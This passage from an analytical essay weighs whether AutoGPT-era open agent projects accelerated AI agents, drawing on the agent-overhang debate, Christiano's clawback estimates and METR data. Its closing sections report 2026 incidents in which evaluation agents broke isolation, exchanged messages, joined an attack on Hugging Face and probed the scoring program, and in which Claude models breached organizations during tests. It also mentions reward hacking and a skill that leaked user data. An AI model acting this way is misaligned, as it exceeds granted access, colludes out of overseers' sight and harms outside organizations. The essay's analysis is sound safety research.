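Other frameworks in the same study had steady or continuously intense activity. New ones also started during the lull, including CrewAI in late 2023 and AgentScope in January 2024. The AgentScope date comes from *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of 15 "leading and enduring" agent frameworks that still includes AutoGPT. A study of enduring projects can't show how many others developers abandoned, but this one does show that people still started serious projects during the lull.

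Research also continued during the lull. *Agentic AutoSurvey* (2025), a paper about having language models write literature surveys, includes a survey of 100 selected agent papers from 2022 to 2025, 75 of which appeared in 2024. The selection does not cover the whole field, but many papers published in early 2024 must have begun during the lull. Researchers also published the GAIA benchmark in November 2023, and AutoGPT's poor score on it gave others a reason to build better agents.

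Even the attention didn't vanish all at once. According to Star History, AutoGPT topped GitHub's list of trending projects on 10 October 2023, well after Chase thought interest had fallen.

Disappointment therefore seems to have reduced talk about agents more than work on them, except in general-purpose projects like SuperAGI. This is evidence against the idea that AutoGPT set the field back. It also weakens the case that AutoGPT sped the field up, because work that continued without the excitement may never have needed it.

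The review of code-writing agents suggests that practical success mattered more. Its search of blogs and other writing outside peer-reviewed journals found nothing from 2023 that met its criteria, six items from 2024 and 34 from 2025. Most of this writing appeared two years after AutoGPT's peak, when code-writing agents had become useful.

### OpenClaw, a viral agent with better models

OpenClaw was as open as AutoGPT and received a similar burst of publicity, but it could use much stronger models. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version on 24 November 2025. The agent runs on the user's own computer, connects to a model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal, Telegram and Discord. Users can add "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular tasks.

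OpenClaw became famous in late January 2026. Anthropic complained that the project's name, then Clawdbot, was too close to Claude, and Steinberger renamed it twice in four days. Meanwhile the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which brought OpenClaw the kind of publicity that ChaosGPT had brought AutoGPT. By 2 March, OpenClaw had more stars than AutoGPT has gained in total.

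| | AutoGPT | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 30 March 2023 | 24 November 2025 |
| Early stars | 100,000 after 22 days | 247,000 after 98 days |
| Forks | 46,800 after three and a half years | 47,700 after 98 days |
| Models | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Several companies' models from 2025 and 2026 |
| Main way to use it at first | Command line | Messaging apps |
| What its creator did next | Raised $12 million for a company | Joined OpenAI |

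Small businesses and freelancers also used OpenClaw in their regular work to find and research potential customers, which some people had tried to do with BabyAGI in 2023. The Chinese technology companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. In March 2026, China restricted its use in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks because of security concerns, while several local governments offered support to businesses building on it.

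AutoGPT's users mostly complained that it wasted their money, while security researchers worried about what OpenClaw could do with access to someone's email and files. Cisco researchers tested a third-party skill for OpenClaw and found that it sent data elsewhere without the user's knowledge.

On 14 February 2026, 82 days after OpenClaw's first release, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. Anthropic's best-known response to OpenClaw was the trademark complaint. In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus, but by May the company was testing a desktop product based on it.

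The contrast between OpenClaw and AutoGPT fits the view that weak models were the main obstacle in 2023, but other differences may have contributed. OpenClaw was easier to use, since people could message it from an app they already had open, and by 2026 many of them had used other agents. The two projects' star counts also aren't strictly comparable, because fake stars became much more common in 2024.

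OpenClaw also shows that a viral open-source agent can change what a laboratory does within three months. OpenAI took about as long to release function calling after AutoGPT appeared, but it had announced its plans beforehand. The lack of a clearer reaction in 2023 is weak evidence that AutoGPT didn't change OpenAI's plans. It is weak because OpenAI was already selling agents by 2026 and had an obvious use for someone who had made a popular one. Hiring Steinberger also doesn't show that OpenAI's agents improved any sooner.

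If OpenClaw would have become popular without AutoGPT's example, an open-source agent would have caught the public's attention by early 2026 at the latest. In that case, AutoGPT brought public interest forward by less than three years. This limit adds little, since the record of spring 2023 already suggests that the delay without AutoGPT would have been weeks or months.

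## What the claim of a reduced agent overhang depends on

Some people who feared powerful AI agents were glad to see AutoGPT, because they thought a few years of weak agents would make strong ones less of a shock. The shock would come from an agent overhang, a gap between what existing models can do as agents and what anyone has built with them. Later work could close that gap suddenly. In the worst case, a lab would release a far better model than GPT-4 into a world with almost no experience of agents, and somebody would write a good scaffold for it the following week.

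On this view, speeding up weak agents was good. The open agent projects deserve credit for that only if they did speed agents up, so the argument depends on the counterfactual acceleration A, the number of days by which the projects brought an outcome forward. Most of the overhang argument depends on A for what agents could do, which the evidence so far suggests is small. The evidence points to a larger A, of weeks or a few months, for public awareness.

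### Mowshowitz's three premises

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the argument in April 2023. In *On AutoGPT* (Mowshowitz, 2023), he wrote that AutoGPT had accomplished almost nothing so far, and that most of the useful results people reported were things GPT-4 could do without it. He still welcomed the program, for reasons that rest on three premises.

His first premise is that people will turn models into agents whatever anyone advises. He would have preferred AI that only answers questions, so that a future model could explain how to build safe fusion power plants without pursuing any goal. But that plan works only if nobody wraps code around the model to make it an agent, and people had just shown that they would, including someone who told ChaosGPT to destroy humanity.

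The number of independent agent projects in spring 2023 supports this premise, but it is evidence only that agents were coming, not of when they would arrive. The overhang argument also depends on AutoGPT having brought them sooner.

The second premise is that it's better to encounter weak agents now than strong ones suddenly. That preference is hard to dispute, but AutoGPT deserves credit on this ground only if people would otherwise have skipped the weak agents. That was unlikely in 2023, because people would still have had plenty of other weak agents to learn from.

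The third premise is that early failures give warning. Mowshowitz hoped for "fire alarms" and chances to correct mistakes, and he wanted people to run experiments that might trigger those alarms. One idea was to tell an agent to collect as much gold as possible in an online game and see whether it tried to take over the game. He suggested a game like Eve Online, where players can pay for accounts with in-game currency, so a successful agent could pay for more and more copies of itself. He also discussed a proposal by Amjad Masad, who runs the programming platform Replit, that the ultimate test of an agent is whether it can make money. Mowshowitz asked whether anyone would commit in advance to worrying if an agent passed.

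A failure can serve as a warning only if it resembles the later danger and somebody acts on it. Sarah Constantin, whose sceptical essay Mowshowitz answered at length, doubted the resemblance. She thought a dangerous agent would need a causal model of the world and goals that stayed the same as its understanding changed. AutoGPT had neither, and she didn't expect either to arrive in the 2020s. If dangerous agents would be that different, practice on AutoGPT would teach people little about them. Mowshowitz replied that the financial rewards for solving these problems were enormous, and that years of tinkering by people across the internet would probably be enough to give agents stable goals.

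He was more pessimistic about whether anyone would act. He predicted that evaluators would find a GPT-5-level model doing things that everyone would once have considered a reason not to release it, and that the company would then add some safeguards, relax its criteria for release and release it anyway. If people respond to warning signs this way, seeing more of them early is much less useful.

*The Agency Overhang* raised the same worry about the gap but drew the opposite conclusion. It called for a pause in training stronger models, during which researchers would study agents built on weaker models such as GPT-3, under tight security. They would move up to GPT-4 only once they understood how the weaker ones formed goals. The essay argued that letting anyone on the internet experiment with agents was reckless. Mowshowitz would presumably reply with his first premise, that nobody was going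 to stop people from doing so.

### Christiano's estimates

In the summer of 2023, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, gave numerical estimates for the argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023). The centre's evaluation team, which had tested GPT-4 before its release and later became METR, was deciding how much to publish about the agents it built for its tests. Detailed results would help people judge the risks, but might also help developers build better agents. Christiano argued for publishing, partly because faster progress on agents didn't seem clearly bad to him.

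Companies were then investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were investing only millions in agents, and agents mattered to overall performance, a little more money could produce a large jump at any time. Christiano compared the unused improvements to "dry tinder". Making some of them early leaves fewer for the big investors who come later, so progress slows then. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would lead to a later slowdown (the clawback) of half a day, and he was open to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

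Suppose there are ten easy ways to improve a scaffold, and large companies would find all ten in 2025. If hobbyists find four of them in 2023, agents are better for two years. In 2025 the companies find only the remaining six, so agents improve less that year than they otherwise would have. By December they are no better than if the hobbyists had done nothing, so the slower progress has cancelled the whole speed-up. If the hobbyists' work also leads the companies to improvements they would have missed, agents stay ahead and the slower progress cancels only part of the speed-up.

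Clawback can't apply to every kind of progress at once. Christiano noted that if all progress happened a day earlier, powerful AI would arrive a full day earlier. He expected clawback in areas that had received little investment, because spending there could still grow quickly. He expected clawback to be negative in areas that already received a lot of investment, meaning that a day gained early would lead to more than a day gained overall.

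He also estimated that a day late in the process would be worth about two days when he was writing. By then, more safety researchers would be working on the problem, and they could learn more by studying failures in systems close to the dangerous ones. He thought the difference was even larger for policy, because governments respond to what AI can already do. In his view, a day for policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

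Even so, he was hesitant about accelerating agents on purpose, called it a "very unleveraged approach to improving safety", and strongly discouraged anyone from trying it. Companies were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher who joined in would add little. He also expected better agents to attract more money to AI in general, which would leave less time to prepare.

### The net effect in days

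Christiano's two estimates combine into a simple formula, although he didn't write it out. Let A be the acceleration in days, r the clawback, and v the value of a later day compared with a day now. Society loses A days of preparation now and gets back rA days later, each worth v. The net effect, measured in days of present preparation, is

rA × v − A = A(rv − 1)

The table shows the result for an acceleration of 30 days.

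| Clawback r | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| 0.25 | −22.5 | −15 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −15 | 0 | +30 |
| 0.9 | −3 | +24 | +78 |

Speeding agents up does more good than harm only if r is greater than 1/v, and nobody has measured either number. Christiano's central guesses of 0.5 for r and 2 for v give a net effect of exactly zero, which fits his description of himself as ambivalent. If v is 2, the result ranges from a loss of 30 days to a gain of 24 across his range for r. If every value in that range is equally likely, r averages 0.45 and the average result is a loss of three days. If v is 4 instead, the average result is a gain of 24 days.

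The formula also assumes that all the acceleration is of one kind. Suppose the open agent projects brought scaffolds forward by 20 days, with a clawback of 0.9, and also persuaded laboratories to train better models 10 days sooner, with no clawback. With v = 2, the first effect is a gain of 16 days and the second a loss of 10, for a net gain of 6. If the figures were 10 days for scaffolds and 20 for models, there would be a net loss of 12 days. The split matters because the projects' influence on laboratories' decisions, which could have had the largest effect, may also have had the least clawback.

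### Why "it would have happened anyway" removes the benefit too

If A is zero, the projects didn't bring agents forward, so they didn't shrink any overhang, and the net effect is zero whatever r and v are. Defenders of the open agent projects therefore can't claim both that the projects did no harm because agents were coming at the same time anyway and that they did good by bringing weak agents forward. Critics likewise can't dismiss AutoGPT as a toy that changed nothing and also blame it for hastening dangerous AI.

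Christiano's own view of AutoGPT implies a small A. He doubted that inventions like it depended on any particular person, and noted that several people had independently developed tools such as LangChain and AutoGPT before such tools worked well. He expected the slow work of fitting models to particular industries to matter more than general designs. If he is right, the open agent projects hardly affected the overhang, even with high r and v. With an A of three days, the table's best result for v = 2 falls from 24 days to 2.4.

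A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that the most important question is whether people would have done something anyway. If someone was going to build ChaosGPT within days of a model's release, then running a careful version of the same test in a controlled setting before release is a clear improvement. Building a more capable ChaosGPT than anyone else would have tried, or building one much sooner, is not obviously an improvement. The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance what others will try.

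The commenter also warned that if every major laboratory builds a risky agent because it expects the others to, "somebody would have done it" becomes true only because they all believe it. The commenter didn't think this applied to ChaosGPT, which someone was going to build whatever the laboratories did. It doesn't seem to apply to AutoGPT either, since Richards and Nakajima don't appear to have been racing each other.

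### Warning without better agents

The projects could have helped in one way even if A for capability was zero. They might have shown the public what agents were, and how people would use them, before anyone else did. People could then have started preparing earlier without agents getting any better. This benefit doesn't depend on a later clawback, and it doesn't reduce the time left to prepare.

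It did reach some of the people who needed it. Another commenter on Christiano's essay, who worked on using language models for alignment research, wrote that some researchers had expected programs like AgentGPT, but that the programs seemed to have "blindsided a lot of people concerned about alignment". Those people had been thinking about AI risk for years, so the open agent projects must have surprised many others too.

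Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in people's understanding of AI capabilities could cut the risk by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration. He called the second figure a wild guess. He reasoned partly that insiders already have a good sense of what models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders, who do less to speed up progress.

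Christiano was writing about careful evaluations, but what most people saw in April 2023 was hype, videos of successful runs and a stunt about destroying humanity. By the autumn, many had concluded that agents didn't work. That was accurate at the time, but as a forecast for two years later it would have been badly wrong. AutoGPT's failures may have reassured some of the people its publicity had alarmed, and Christiano considered underestimating AI one of the easiest ways for precautions to fail. No survey followed the same people from April to December 2023, which would have been the way to find out whether the alarm or the reassurance was greater.

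### Whether overhangs happen

The argument assumes that unused potential builds up and is then released quickly. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published in December 2023, looked for this pattern elsewhere and found no good example. It was motivated by the question of whether a ban on AI development would lead to a burst of progress when it ended, because computer hardware would have improved in the meantime. It examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for steady growth, followed by a pause with an outside cause and then a rapid return to the old trend.

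The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang. It rose steadily until 1939, when factories switched to war production, and then barely rose until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, which private buyers could get after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose extremely fast for two years, almost back to its old trend. In 2023, people feared that AI was in a similar position, with powerful models that nobody had yet built into agents, like jet engines that nobody had yet put in a car.

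AI Impacts added that the gap may have lasted only because land speed records have little economic or military importance. If they had mattered more, someone would probably have built a jet car earlier. Agents are commercially important, which suggests that companies would have noticed a large gap and started to close it without AutoGPT. In that case, the projects had less overhang to reduce.

Progress in optical cables looks even more like an overhang on a graph, but for a different reason. It stalled because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once, and jumped when all three were ready. Agents in 2023 may have been in a similar position. They needed longer context windows, more reliable tool calls and models that could recover from their own mistakes, and hobbyists couldn't supply any of these by rewriting a scaffold. If so, the later jump would have been just as large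 no matter how many people had tried AutoGPT.

This evidence is limited because AI Impacts looked for pauses with an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, while the agent overhang is supposed to come from neglect. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a commenter considered whether the US navy's growth between the world wars might be another example. The commenter concluded that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation, and that overhang is uncommon but not unheard of.

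Even if there was an agent overhang, slower progress later may not offset much of the speedup from early work. One commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that working on agents now also makes people better at building powerful agents later. The experience and tools from 2023 would still be available when stronger models arrived. AI Impacts makes a related point that bans drive away investors and talented people, who may not come back quickly. By the same logic, a craze that brings people into a field could speed it up for years.

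A simple growth model gives the same result. Suppose the ability of agents doubles every 120 days, and a better scaffold gives it a one-time boost of 10%. Agents then reach every later level 16.5 days sooner (120 × log₂ 1.1), and this lead never shrinks. Here r is zero, because none of the speed-up is clawed back later. Clawback requires that others would have added the same 10% later anyway, as in the example of the ten scaffold improvements. Christiano knew of the view that early progress builds momentum, but thought that the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it.

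At least some of the speed-up from scaffolds probably came back in this sense. Once new models did better in a very short loop, the gains from the elaborate scaffolds of 2024 mostly stopped mattering, so r for those scaffolds may have been close to 1. This supports the overhang argument, but much of the work on those scaffolds came from universities, and AutoGPT's own scaffold had hardly helped GPT-4.

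Another reader of Christiano's essay questioned an assumption behind v. A later day is worth more only if people are still around to use it, and the reader thought there was a real chance that the next big jump in capability would be catastrophic. The danger is greatest if existing models need only a good scaffold to cause the catastrophe, since closing the gap would then bring it forward. Christiano, however, thought that if GPT-4 could already transform the world with the right scaffold, the most important thing would be to find that out quickly, get useful work from it and avoid training anything stronger.

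### Habryka's objection

Clawback was one of Christiano's two reasons for worrying less about agents, but by his own numbers, it alone made better agents neither good nor bad overall. He leaned towards thinking they were good because of his other reason, that a scaffolded agent is an unusually safe kind of AI. It works in steps that people can read, and at each step the model does roughly what a person would consider sensible. A better scaffold also lets developers get the same ability from a weaker model, which he thought was less likely to deceive the people training it.

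The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the most ambitious version of this claim, using the characters in the Generative Agents experiment as their main example. Such an agent keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary language, in files that anyone can open. A person gives it a goal by writing the goal down, and the agent can distinguish the goal from the means of reaching it. Many other AI systems learn their goals from a numerical reward, which can go wrong. One system was rewarded for the height of a red Lego brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead of stacking it on a blue one.

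Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which implied a roughly 10% chance that advanced AI, once developed, would escape human control with catastrophic results. They thought the rise of language agents should lower that figure about tenfold. Their argument is separate from the overhang argument because it concerns what kind of agent people build rather than when they build it. It would count in favour of the open agent projects only if those projects made developers more likely to choose readable designs.

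Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, didn't expect those designs to last. In a comment on Christiano's essay, he wrote that AutoGPT didn't work, and that he knew of no ordinary task where splitting the work among separate calls to a model beat good prompting. He predicted that developers would instead train agents end to end, using reinforcement learning on complicated tasks. Such a model would do more of its planning internally, where nobody could read it. He considered this one of the least safe ways to build agents.

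Christiano replied that models did much better when they reasoned in written steps before answering, which they had learned to do from human writing. He expected the benefits of written reasoning and tool use to keep growing. He gave a 50% chance that splitting up tasks would help about as much as written reasoning did. He guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", probably smaller than training on human ratings had made.

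Three years later, Habryka looks right about the training, which is probably the main reason simple loops began to work. Christiano was right that written reasoning and tool use would become more important, and that trained agents would still use tools made for people, such as a Linux command line. But outside developers can no longer see some of that reasoning, including GPT-6 Astra's.

This weakens the safety case for speeding up agents in 2023. If the readable agents were a passing stage, the open agent projects didn't steer the field towards a safer design, and only their effect on the overhang can justify any speed-up. A commenter on Christiano's essay also suggested that almost all developers would build agents on language models by default, in which case readable agents didn't need a boost.

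### METR's time horizons

If the open agent projects had used up easy improvements, agents should have improved more slowly afterwards than they otherwise would have. METR's time horizon is the obvious measure to check. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

Progress therefore sped up after the craze, but it might have sped up even more without the projects, so clawback could still be right. The speedup also doesn't confirm momentum, because reinforcement learning and better models explain it more directly. METR also runs models in its own scaffolds, so its results would be much the same if nobody had downloaded AutoGPT.

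The effect would in any case be too small to see. Suppose the projects brought agents forward by 30 days, and slower progress over the two years from the start of 2024 offset half of that gain. Those two years would then contain 15 days less progress, a reduction of about 2%. Without that slowdown, the horizon would have doubled every 87 days instead of every 89.

METR's measurements aren't nearly that precise. In March 2026, its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* described a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about 29 days of progress, nearly twice the clawback in this example.

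### The agent incidents of 2026

The warning premise is easier to check, because capable agents have caused serious trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

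Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own at the end of July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that the breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

In 2023, AutoGPT's users learned that agents repeat searches, invent facts and run up bills. The sensible responses were spending caps, step limits and human approval of each command. None of these prepares anyone for hundreds of agents that find a way to communicate and then attack another company. AutoGPT's developers did warn about unauthorised actions, which was the right general lesson. But they had built in an approval step before most users had seen an agent fail.

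One commenter on Christiano's essay had come closer in 2023. Christiano had written that agents might become about as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The commenter replied that if one agent scored another's proposed actions, the second might learn to exploit the first. The commenter based this prediction on how the systems worked rather than on AutoGPT's failures.

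If the 2023 failures had served as a warning, some law, safety framework or laboratory rule from before the 2026 incidents should cite them as a reason for a precaution. No well-known one does, though an unpublished one might, since laboratories keep many of their rules private. But the most relevant precaution is testing, before release, whether a model can act as a dangerous agent, and the Alignment Research Center had already tested GPT-4 this way before AutoGPT appeared. Its team continued that work afterwards, and AutoGPT may have made it easier to explain why the work mattered.

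Governments and laboratories did react when agents could do real damage. China restricted OpenClaw in government agencies and banks in March 2026, about two months after it became famous. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's August report, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic announced a halt to its external cybersecurity evaluations the same month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Mowshowitz's fire alarms therefore seem to work, but the ones that prompted these reactions came from capable agents in 2026.

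They also came after a long period in which anyone could watch agents improve. The attack on Hugging Face began a little over 39 months after Richards published AutoGPT. If the open agent projects brought public awareness forward by three months, people would still have had about 36 months to get used to the idea without the projects. The extra three months could have helped someone preparing for capable agents, but the change would have been gradual without them.
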